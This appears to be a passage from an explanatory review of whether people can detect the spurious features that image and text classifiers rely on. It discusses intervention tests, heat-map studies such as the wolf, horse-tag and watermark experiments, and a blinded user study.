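# Whether people can find the spurious features that AI models exploit

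## What a spurious feature is, and what counts as finding one

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as X-rays into diseased and healthy or film reviews into positive and negative. Its developers collect examples already marked with the right answer, called the label. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match the labels on most of these examples, called the training data, so the developers don't write the sorting rule themselves. A feature is any property of the input that could affect the output, such as a bright pixel, a word or the outline of a bone.

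A spurious feature, or shortcut, is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. A model can learn to use one because training optimizes only for matching the labels, not for using the features its developers had in mind. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical images, lists several documented cases. Some classifiers detected collapsed lungs from the chest drains used to treat them, and in one dataset the identity of the scanner predicted hip fracture labels perfectly. A classifier that relies on such features scores well on new images from the same source but may fail on an untreated patient or a new machine.

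Such cues usually enter the data through some third factor. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith et al., 2021) describes a classifier trained to detect a diagnosis in patient records from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how often they see the condition and in how their staff write, and one may open every record with the same boilerplate. The boilerplate predicts the diagnosis because it identifies the hospital, but it is useless within any single hospital. Other correlations exist in the world before anyone collects data. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of waterbirds, which appear in front of water more often than landbirds do.

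Sometimes nobody knows where a cue came from. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, a classifier for Covid-19 responded to the letter R marking the patient's right side on X-rays, and the researchers could only guess why. Newer machines might print the letter more often, or staff might find it easier to lay the marker on the detector when a patient lies face down, as many Covid patients did.

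### One tag and two hundred X-rays

*Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis. She does not know that the model relies on a hospital tag in the image. To use invented numbers, there might be 200 X-rays, half of them showing disease, with the tag on 80 of the diseased knees and 20 of the healthy ones.

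| | Tag | No tag |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 80 | 20 |
| Healthy | 20 | 80 |

The rule "tag means disease" is right on 160 of 200 images, because 80 diseased images have the tag and 80 healthy ones don't. The tag is therefore informative, meaning that knowing whether it is there helps to predict the label, whether or not any model uses it. Researchers also express this as an odds ratio. The odds of disease are 4 to 1 with the tag and 1 to 4 without it, so the odds ratio is 16. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. Another common measure is the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing, 1.0 for a perfect score and 0.80 for the tag alone. At a second hospital that puts the tag on 50 diseased and 50 healthy images, the same rule is right on 100 of 200 images, which is no better than chance.

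All of these figures come from the data alone. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 160 of the 200 images. One responds only to the tag. The other responds to the narrowing of the joint and gets 40 difficult cases wrong. The table is the same for both, so nobody can use it to tell them apart. Counting how often each classifier answers "disease" on tagged and untagged images would not be enough to show whether it uses the tag either. A perfect classifier that ignored the tag would still answer "disease" on 80% of the tagged images and 20% of the untagged ones, because those are the proportions that show disease.

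Someone who reports a spurious feature is therefore making up to three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the feature is informative, which a measured association, such as the one in the table, is enough to establish. The second is that a particular model relies on the feature, meaning that changing the feature alone changes the model's output. Showing this requires making that change. The third is that the reliance is illegitimate, which is a judgement about medicine and hospitals that can't be established by counting over the 200 images.

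### Testing for reliance

An intervention test adds, removes or alters one feature and measures how the model's predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues start with images that lack the cue and that the model does not place in the class associated with it. They add the cue and record the share of images that the model then assigns to that class. They counted a model as relying on a cue if this share was above 0.85, and as normal if it stayed below 0.1 for every cue and class. The tag classifier in the example would score 1 and the joint classifier 0.

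Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, shuffle a variable across cases instead of adding it. This keeps the variable's overall frequency but breaks its link to the label. They then divide the model's error after shuffling by its error before. The tag classifier's error would rise from 20% to 50%, a ratio of 2.5, while the joint classifier's ratio would stay at 1, which means no reliance. Their larger point is that many models can fit the same data almost equally well while relying on quite different information, so a finding about one model may not hold for another.

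In practice, a model may not rely on a feature that is strongly associated with a label. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, used sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They selected ten surface patterns with strong statistical ties to a label, then had a language model rewrite the pairs to remove the pattern but keep the logical relation. The language model BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and its relative RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio was 10.01. Similarly, an odds ratio of 16 for a hospital tag would not guarantee that a model relies on the tag.

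This is partly because predictive value alone does not determine which features a network uses. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, trained a standard image network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour predicted the label less reliably. For the same reason, a network could rely on a large but mediocre cue and leave a small tag unused.

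Interventions can also mislead, because an edit may affect a model for reasons unrelated to the cue. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) swapped the left-right markers between Covid-positive and Covid-negative X-rays, then swapped random patches of the same size as a control. Swapping the markers shifted the predictions significantly more. It is harder to change one cue in text without changing anything else. Ravuru and Srivastava concede that a rewrite cannot hold every other property of a sentence fixed, and that when several patterns disappear together, the measured effect is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes.

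Two easier tests do not establish that a model relies on a particular spurious feature. One is to try the model at another hospital. The models of DeGrave and colleagues lost half their predictive performance on outside data, which suggested that they used shortcuts but did not identify any. This test could also have missed one cue, the patient's position in the frame, because it was predictive in both collections. The other test is to look for the cue in the model's internal activations. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) could partly recover patients' ages from chest X-ray classifiers that nobody had trained to predict age. They then compared models that encoded age about equally well. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in models trained on age-balanced data, and by 47% in models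 trained on skewed data. Finding age information in a model therefore did not show which kind it was. To find out, they had to vary how strongly the models encoded age and measure how the performance gap between ages changed.

### Deciding that a cue is illegitimate

Brown and colleagues also note that using such attributes can be right, so a model's reliance on one is not in itself a fault. For example, breast cancer is more common in women, and a model that ignored sex might serve its patients worse.

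Invariance makes the judgement more exact. The correct label is invariant to a feature if changing the feature leaves the label the same, and a model's prediction can be invariant in the same sense. Adding a tag to an X-ray doesn't change whether the patient has arthritis, so the label is invariant to the tag. If the model's prediction changes with the tag, the model is responding to a feature that doesn't affect the correct label. Feder and colleagues call a check for this an invariance test. They pair it with a sensitivity test, which makes the smallest change that should flip the label and checks whether the prediction flips too.

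*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows with toy restaurant reviews that informativeness and invariance vary separately. Suppose 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. The word "pizza" then predicts the label, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change the reviewer's verdict. Now suppose "is" and "isn't" are equally common in positive and negative reviews, so "delicious" appears as often in complaints ("isn't delicious") as in praise. The word alone then predicts nothing, but replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the meaning of the sentence. Eisenstein was responding to a proposal to treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, and concludes that any useful definition of spuriousness requires domain knowledge.

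Formal definitions do not remove that need. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits an input into a core part and a spurious part and compares two situations, training and deployment. The spurious part must carry information about the label *y* that the core part lacks during training, and none during deployment:

- in training, *z*(spurious) depends on *y*, given *z*(core)
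- in deployment, *z*(spurious) is independent of *y*, given *z*(core)

The tag meets the definition if the model will be used at the second hospital. If the model will only be used at the first, the tag keeps helping and the definition does not apply, so researchers need to specify which deployment they mean. They rarely do, according to *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024), which reviewed the reasons 287 papers gave for objecting to a correlation. The most common reason, given in 126 papers, was that the correlation would not hold on new data. Some papers gave more than one reason; 104 objected that the correlation was irrelevant to the task, 80 that it was harmful, and 53 that a human would not use the cue. Only 12 relied on a causal definition. In May 2026, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*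 (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) still found no unified formal definition in the field.

These grounds can conflict. The lake behind a duck is irrelevant to the duck's anatomy, but people use context too, as *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, acknowledges. It counts reliance on the background as a fault when the background alone triggers the answer, with no bird in the picture. So the same correlation may be tolerable in one model and a defect in another. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) treats a human judge as unavoidable because a model has little knowledge of the world beyond the statistics of its dataset. The paper's method revealed that the chests of Covid patients were closer to the scanner, but a person had to recognise that this reflected positioning and not disease.

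### What people look at and what they are asked

The simplest thing an inspector can examine is the raw data, for example by paging through the X-rays and noticing the tags. Feature attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input matters to a prediction, and often show the scores as a heat map over the image. Concept scores estimate how much a prediction depends on a concept the inspector supplies, such as "hospital tag". Influence methods rank the training examples by their effect on one prediction, so for a tagged test image they might rank tagged training images highly. Inspectors can also study features inside the network, for example with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that finds directions in the activations that often respond to one describable thing each.

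A heat map that highlights the tag suggests that the model relies on it, but an intervention still has to confirm this. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution methods can highlight a cue the model does not rely on. It also matters whether the cue is known, meaning that the inspector was told of it or suspected it beforehand, or unknown. Their blinded user study tested this difference. Concept scores require a known cue, because someone has to name the concept first.

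Annotator feedback consists of judgements by crowd workers, experts or researchers on whether a feature is relevant to a task. The questions tend to be narrow. For *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), workers checked whether the highlighted regions in a set of images showed the same pattern. For *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), they saw a word together with sentences containing it and judged whether it was a genuine clue or a shortcut. Their agreement was good, at 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though the paper calls the task "sometimes subjective". Such judgements help show whether a feature is legitimate, but they cannot establish whether a model relies on it, and they cover only features that some method has already extracted. *Spuriosity Rankings* warns that its method detects only a subset.

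Some studies of informativeness measure the association between a feature and the label. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test a chest X-ray collection for one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network separates Covid from non-Covid images with an AUC clearly different from 0.50, the property is a shortcut in that collection. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in a public collection called COVIDx, but neither was a shortcut in three collections curated by medical professionals. A model trained on COVIDx could therefore exploit sharpness, but an intervention test is needed to determine whether a particular model does.

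A human informativeness test shows people only the part of the input a model can use and asks them to predict the label. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, blacked out 95% of the pixels in small photographs. Four participants then picked the correct class out of ten 19.2% of the time, compared with roughly 94% for people who see whole images, while the networks' accuracy stayed above 92%. This shows that the networks can classify images from pixels that are nearly useless to people, but not that they depend on those pixels alone when given the whole image.

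The score also depends on what participants have had a chance to learn. Carter and colleagues gave theirs no training images. People who saw only the corner of an X-ray with the hospital tag would have to guess if they had no labelled examples. After a few dozen, they could be right 80% of the time. A low score can therefore mean either that people cannot perceive the signal or just that they haven't been told which label it goes with. Even a high score would not show whether the model uses the tag.

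## Wolves, horses and watermarks: early heat-map successes and a 2026 retest

Two early demonstrations seemed to show that people could find a shortcut just by looking at a good explanation of a model's predictions. The first appeared in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, a feature attribution method. LIME hides parts of an input, records how the model's output changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. For a photograph, the explanation is the set of patches that counted most towards the predicted class.

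To test whether such explanations help people, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier. They chose 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from one of Google's image networks. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

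The 27 subjects were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier got eight right but mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with explanations and answered again. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

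| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped, but the task was easy. Both mistakes pointed to snow, which is probably why 12 students named it without any explanation. Everyone saw the explanations second, so part of the gain may come from seeing the same ten pictures twice. The students also never saw a good classifier, so the experiment could not test whether a wrong explanation would mislead them. If LIME had highlighted snow for a classifier that used the animals' faces, their trust might have fallen just as far. Later user studies, including another with wolves and huskies, examine how people use explanations.

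Another experiment in the same paper did let people compare two models. One classifier had learned to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, partly from headers and authors' names. It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects. A second classifier, trained after the researchers removed many of those features, was right on 88.6% of the posts and 69.0% of the web pages. Crowd workers who saw explanations from both models side by side were good at picking the second, although the first had scored higher on held-out posts.

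Ribeiro later co-wrote *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022), which warns against reading too much into a few explanations. In one example, the word "memorable" had an importance of 0.48 for a sentiment classifier in a particular sentence. Only 3.1% of more strongly positive words were at least as important, although a reader might infer from that sentence that such words would be. To make a rule about these words correct 90% of the time, the researchers had to widen its range of importance to between −0.01 and 1, which is too wide to be very informative.

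### The tag on the horse pictures

The second demonstration was more impressive because nobody had planted the cue. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) first reported it, and Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) made it widely known in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They studied a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, both trained to recognise objects in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. A Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of model that summarises small patches of an image statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two models found horses about equally well, with average precision of 82% and 80%.

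The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. This method starts with the model's output score and works backwards, dividing each unit's score among its inputs according to how much each contributed, until the whole output score is divided among the pixels. The score was concentrated on the horse and rider for the deep network, but on a photographer's copyright tag in the bottom left corner for the Fisher vector model. The researchers then found similar tags on about 20% of the horse pictures. They said the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

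Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer classified it as a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the model classified that picture as a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's output. The heat map suggested where to edit, but these edits are an intervention test and would establish the Fisher vector model's reliance on the tag even without the map.

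The same researchers missed one spurious feature when they inspected the heat maps for all 20 object classes by hand. They had padded the borders of photographs to make them square, and the deep network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from plain blue padding. They noticed this only after a program grouped the maps by similarity, and they confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

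The two horse maps don't by themselves show that LRP can distinguish a model that uses a tag from one that ignores it, because the two models differed in much more than their use of the tag. The Fisher vector model worked on high-resolution images and the deep network on low-resolution ones, and the researchers used different LRP rules for each. Any of these differences could have changed the maps.

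### Cats, dogs and a watermark

In February 2026, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran the missing control. They trained networks of one design on the same photographs and varied only how the watermark was distributed. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection, using a translucent logo with some text near the top of the picture:

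- **Confounded:** the watermark is on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- **Balanced:** it is on half of the dogs and half of the cats.
- **No watermark:** it is absent.

The confounded version has the same proportions as the invented X-ray example, so the watermark alone would give an AUC of 0.80. For each version, the researchers trained networks on five random splits of the data, with five random starting points per split. They tested every network on all three versions.

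| Trained on | AUC, confounded test | AUC, balanced test | AUC, no-watermark test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Within each split, the three versions use the same test photographs and differ only in their watermarks. The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 therefore comes from moving the watermarks, which shows that the confounded networks relied on them. The balanced networks did equally well wherever the watermarks were.

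Next came the heat maps. The researchers made a watermarked copy of every test photograph and applied five attribution methods to both copies: two variants of LRP (called LRP-ε and LRP-αβ), Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and Deconvolution. For comparison they also ran an edge filter, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours and uses no information about the model. They scored each map by the relative importance of the watermarked area:

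relative importance = average importance of a pixel in the watermarked area ÷ average importance of a pixel in the whole image

A score of 1 means the area receives importance in proportion to its size. The logo and text cover 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12% of the picture, so at a score of 2 they receive about 24% of the total importance.

Clark and colleagues set out what four explanations of a high score would predict. If attribution follows informativeness, the confounded networks should score much higher than the others. If it follows suppression, the balanced networks should also score high, though probably a little lower than the confounded ones. If it follows novelty, high scores should appear mainly in the networks that had never seen a watermark. If it follows salience, or how much something stands out in the picture, every network should score high on watermarked copies and low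 on clean ones. They also allowed that none of these explanations would fit, or that several would apply at once.

### Features that help without predicting anything

A suppressor is a feature that has no association with the label but helps a model to clean up another feature that does. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain it with two measurements. The first, *x*₁, is the true signal *z* plus some noise. The second, *x*₂, is the noise alone. Suppose that the signal and the noise are each either +1 or −1, and that the four combinations are equally common:

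| Label *z* | Noise | *x*₁ = *z* + noise | *x*₂ = noise | *x*₁ − *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A model given only *x*₂ can do no better than chance, because +1 and −1 are equally common under both labels. A model given only *x*₁ can be right 75% of the time, because values of 2 and −2 determine the label, while 0 leaves both labels equally likely. A model that subtracts *x*₂ from *x*₁ is always right. Its weights for *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 1 and −1, so an attribution method based on the size of the weights will assign the two features equal importance.

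An intervention test can also flag an uninformative feature. Shuffling *x*₂ across cases lowers this model's accuracy from 100% to 75%, so the model relies on *x*₂ even though *x*₂ is uninformative. Wilming and colleagues show that shuffling and deleting features both give importance to suppressors in their more general version of the example. Measuring how each feature varies with the model's output gives *x*₂ a score of zero.

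A translucent watermark over a dog's ear can be a suppressor. A network may need to detect the watermark to subtract it and recover the ear. Someone who saw the watermark highlighted and tried to correct the network could make it worse.

### What the maps showed

The results fitted salience best. These are the average scores for watermarked cat pictures:

| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | No-watermark networks |
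|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter (no model) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

On clean copies of the same pictures, the attribution methods' scores were between about 1.0 and 1.25. Across all the networks, whether a picture had a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the score (R²), depending on the method. Whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced group explained 2% or 3%. The methods assigned the watermark the most importance in the no-watermark networks, which could not have learned anything about it. When these networks are included, training explains 8% to 31% of the variation, but much of that reflects the watermark being new to them, and none of it helps to find a shortcut.

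The people who looked at the horse map in 2019 were right that the Fisher vector model used the tag, as their edits showed. But if LRP behaves on that model as it did on the 2026 networks, the tag would also have stood out on the map of a similar model that had learned nothing from it. In that case, a viewer could not have told from the maps alone which model used the tag.

The maps may have highlighted watermarks because the watermarks did affect the networks' output. A network that has never seen a watermark may still react to one, and the no-watermark networks did get slightly worse when watermarks appeared, falling from 0.90 to 0.87 on the balanced test. The balanced networks may have been subtracting the watermark. In both cases the highlighting could be accurate and still be useless as a sign of a shortcut.

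Another of the study's experiments counts against that reading. Clark and colleagues repeated everything with the brightness scale reversed, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed almost exactly as before. Yet Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance with the watermark than without it. LRP-αβ and Deconvolution still gave it more, so two variants of LRP produced opposite results. In LRP, the importance assigned to a pixel depends partly on the number that encodes it, which would explain why a bright logo gains or loses importance with the choice of scale.

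A separate test on 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles used overall lightness as the cue. The AUC of networks trained on darkened animals and brightened vehicles fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness stopped being informative. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to the change in lightness only in networks for which lightness had been informative, as a shortcut detector should, although it had not made this distinction with the watermarks.

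### How far the retest reaches

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024) had already found that popular attribution methods often failed to beat edge detectors or random scores across three kinds of network. The 2026 study is narrower than its title suggests. Its networks had only three convolutional layers, and none was a Fisher vector model, so it did not rerun the horse experiment. It also did not test LIME, so the wolf study has to be judged on its own design. The researchers left every method on its default settings, arguing that tuning a method until it highlights the right objects would require knowing the answer in advance. That is reasonable, but a better general-purpose setting may exist.

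A more serious limitation is that they took the absolute value of every map, which discards the difference between evidence for and against a class. In a confounded network, the watermark should push nearly every picture towards "dog", while in a balanced network it should favour neither animal. A signed map might show that difference, and the 2019 maps were signed. The study also had no human viewers and assumed that people would notice an area with twice the average importance. It did not compare the watermark with the cat or dog, which may have scored higher.

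The 3% figure also makes the methods look slightly worse than they are, because it pools watermarked and clean pictures. For LRP-αβ on watermarked cats, the confounded networks averaged 2.11 and the balanced ones 1.77. The reported standard errors imply that scores for single pictures vary by about 0.35 around each average. If those scores follow a bell curve, someone who knew both averages and guessed how a network was trained from one picture's score would be wrong about three times in ten, but would almost never be wrong using scores from hundreds of pictures.

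### The comparison a heat map needs

A heat map could therefore be evidence of a shortcut if the viewer could compare it with a second map, made with the same method from the same picture, for a network of the same design that had seen the cue equally often in every class. Compared with a network that had never seen the watermark, the confounded network would seem not to rely on it, since 2.11 is well below 3.18. Comparing watermarked and clean copies of a picture for a single network would not help either, because the watermark stood out in that comparison for all three kinds of network.

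Combining many maps does not replace this control, because averaging does not remove a bias that all the maps share. It can still help find candidate shortcuts. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports that tables of importance by image region can reveal shortcuts, even ones that appear in only a small fraction of pictures.

Some researchers have begun to include the comparison in their studies. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tests its attribution method on classifiers trained with a shortcut injected at rates from 0% to 100%. As the classifiers relied more on the shortcut, their accuracy on clean pictures fell, and so did the importance the method gave to genuine concepts. The correlations between the two were 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal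 Scoring Correlations*, rank image regions by importance for three models: the one under test, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as the patient's sex. If the tested model's ranking is closer to the sex predictor's than to the balanced model's, it may be using sex as a shortcut. They describe this evidence as correlational, so it does not replace an intervention.

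The method works even when nobody can see the cue, but only if someone has recorded the attribute. Achara and colleagues could balance their brain scans by sex because the data listed each patient's sex. Nobody could have balanced the horse pictures for the copyright tag until someone noticed it.

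## A blinded experiment on finding flaws nobody has described

Noticing a cue that nobody has mentioned is harder than checking for a suspected one, such as a hospital tag. Adebayo and colleagues designed an experiment to find out whether explanations enable people to notice unmentioned cues. Researchers had previously used explanations to expose shortcuts, as in the wolf and horse examples, but participants in user studies often failed to find a model's faults with similar help. Adebayo and colleagues thought prior knowledge might explain the difference, because the successes often involved a cue that someone already suspected.

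### Planting a cue in one class

The experiment used three collections of images. The first contained hand X-rays, which a network had to sort into five stages of development from infancy to after puberty. The others contained knee X-rays graded from 0 to 4 for arthritis and photographs of ten dog breeds. The researchers also prepared three cues: a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They planted a cue by adding it to the training images of only one class. For example, the tag would appear on all the pre-puberty hand X-rays and no others.

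The researchers had planted the cue themselves, so they knew what a correct explanation should show. They still had to check that each network had learned to use the cue, so they ran their intervention test, adding the cue to images that the network had placed in other classes. The spurious score is the share of these images that the network then switches to the cue's class.

The study called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for any cue, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. Models that relied moderately on a cue fell between these thresholds, so the study compares clear cases. The score rules out only the three planted cues, so a normal model could still have been using another shortcut in the data, as Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge.

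### Known cues, unknown cues and false alarms

An engineer who suspects the tag can choose tagged X-rays and see whether the heat maps highlight it. An engineer who suspects nothing may look only at untagged X-rays, and would have to notice something odd about their heat maps. Adebayo and colleagues tested both situations by comparing heat maps with SSIM, a standard measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. They counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

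They tested four attribution methods. The plain gradient measures how sharply the output responds to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds it up as the image fades in from black. Guided Backpropagation works backwards through the network and discards negative signals on the way. These are the average scores for the tag on hand X-rays:

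| Measure | Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Spurious model on tagged images; ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown cue | Spurious and normal models, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal models, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
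| False alarm against ideal | Normal model on tagged images; ideal map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

A high score is good only in the first row, where it means the map picks out the tag. In the second row, it means the flawed model's maps look like a sound model's, so they don't reveal the flaw. In the last two rows, it means a sound model may look flawed.

Maps of untagged images give little warning because there is no tag to highlight. The map has to assign importance to something else, most likely the hand, where a viewer would expect it. With Guided Backpropagation, the two kinds of model produced highly similar maps. The other methods' maps did differ, with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39, which count as weak on the paper's own scale. But an engineer with one model sees only one of the two maps and cannot tell that it is the unusual one. Two normal models trained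 from different random starting points might also produce different maps, and none of the four measures shows how much those maps would differ.

False alarms were common. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps for normal models resembled the ideal tag map slightly more (0.76) than its maps for spurious models did (0.71). Someone looking for the tag would have seen signs of it in both, much as the watermark stood out for every network in the 2026 retest. With the blur, the known-cue scores for hand X-rays fell to between 0.13 and 0.21, so even someone who suspected the blur would have had trouble confirming it from a heat map.

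Concept scores, computed with a method called TCAV, gave fewer false alarms. TCAV takes example images of a concept, finds a direction in the network's activations that separates them from other images, and measures how moving in that direction affects the network's score for a class. For the hand images, the concepts included finger joints, the wrist and other regions that a radiologist would check. With only these anatomical concepts, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between spurious and normal models. When they added the tag or the stripes to the list, the scores showed the models' reliance on them, but even then the method did not detect reliance on the blur.

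Influence methods also require the engineer to suspect the tag, since she has to choose a tagged test image. A common quality check counts how many of the most influential training images belong to the same class as the test image. This number went up for spurious models, so she might trust a model more because of its shortcut.

### Information that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In their toy example, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, compared with 1.000 for perfect maps. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated the similarity of two random images at less than 0.00023. The scale evidently depends heavily on the setup, so labels such as "weak" and "moderate" may not carry over from one experiment to another.

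Their alternative is to train a second classifier, a detector, to tell from a model's explanation whether the model relies on a planted cue. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. They trained the detector on 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30. On one of their two datasets, the detector was right at least 98% of the time when it used Integrated Gradients maps, even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would alert a person. On the other dataset, accuracy for images without the cue from unrelated classes was between 59% and 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

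The maps therefore contain more information about reliance than people can apparently use, although the study did not test human viewers. The result doesn't help much with an unknown cue, because the detector learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already sorted by their use of that cue. An engineer with a single network has no such set to learn from.

### What the participants decided

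Similarity scores can't show what a person would conclude, so Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups, told one about possible spurious cues and left the other blinded. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV concept scores, influential training images or, as a control, only the model's predictions. These are the median ratings:

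| Explanation | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, blinded | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Blinded participants rated the spurious model 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 when they saw any of the three kinds of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues marked all three reductions as statistically significant. The explanations reduced trust, but a 3 is the middle of the scale and weak grounds for withdrawing a model. Only informed participants who saw concept scores rated it as low as 2. The researchers conclude that none of the methods was effective for blinded users.

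That conclusion is fair if an effective method has to make people reject the model, but it is too strong if raising doubts is enough. Blinded users of SmoothGrad and concept scores rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, while the control group rated both models equally. Users of influential examples, however, gave both models a 3, so they may just have become more cautious.

The informed group's results are also less clear than they first appear. Concept-score users rated both models one point lower when they knew about possible cues, so the gap between the models stayed the same. Some of their rejection may have come from general suspicion. The warning changed neither median for SmoothGrad users, and informed participants who saw only predictions even preferred the spurious model. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so a few people could account for some of these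 differences.

Adebayo and colleagues do not report whether the dog pictures that participants saw contained the cue, and this affects how much weight the blinded result deserves. If the pictures lacked the cue, the blinded group had to find the flaw from maps that gave almost no sign of it. Participants had a fair chance only if the cue was there, and in that case they mostly failed to act on it.

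### Why explanations helped in another study

The same year, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, reached a more favourable result with wolves and huskies. Their network, like the one in the original study, classified the animals by the background. They asked people to predict the network's answers rather than to say whether they trusted it. In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the network's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Explanations appeared only during the study phase, so nobody could use a heat map to work out an answer during the test. Each of the 242 participants saw at most one kind of explanation. Some got no heat map, and others got a map of the visually striking parts of the picture, which was unrelated to the network.

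| Explanation while studying | Correct, session 1 | Correct, session 2 | Correct, session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Unrelated map | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% |
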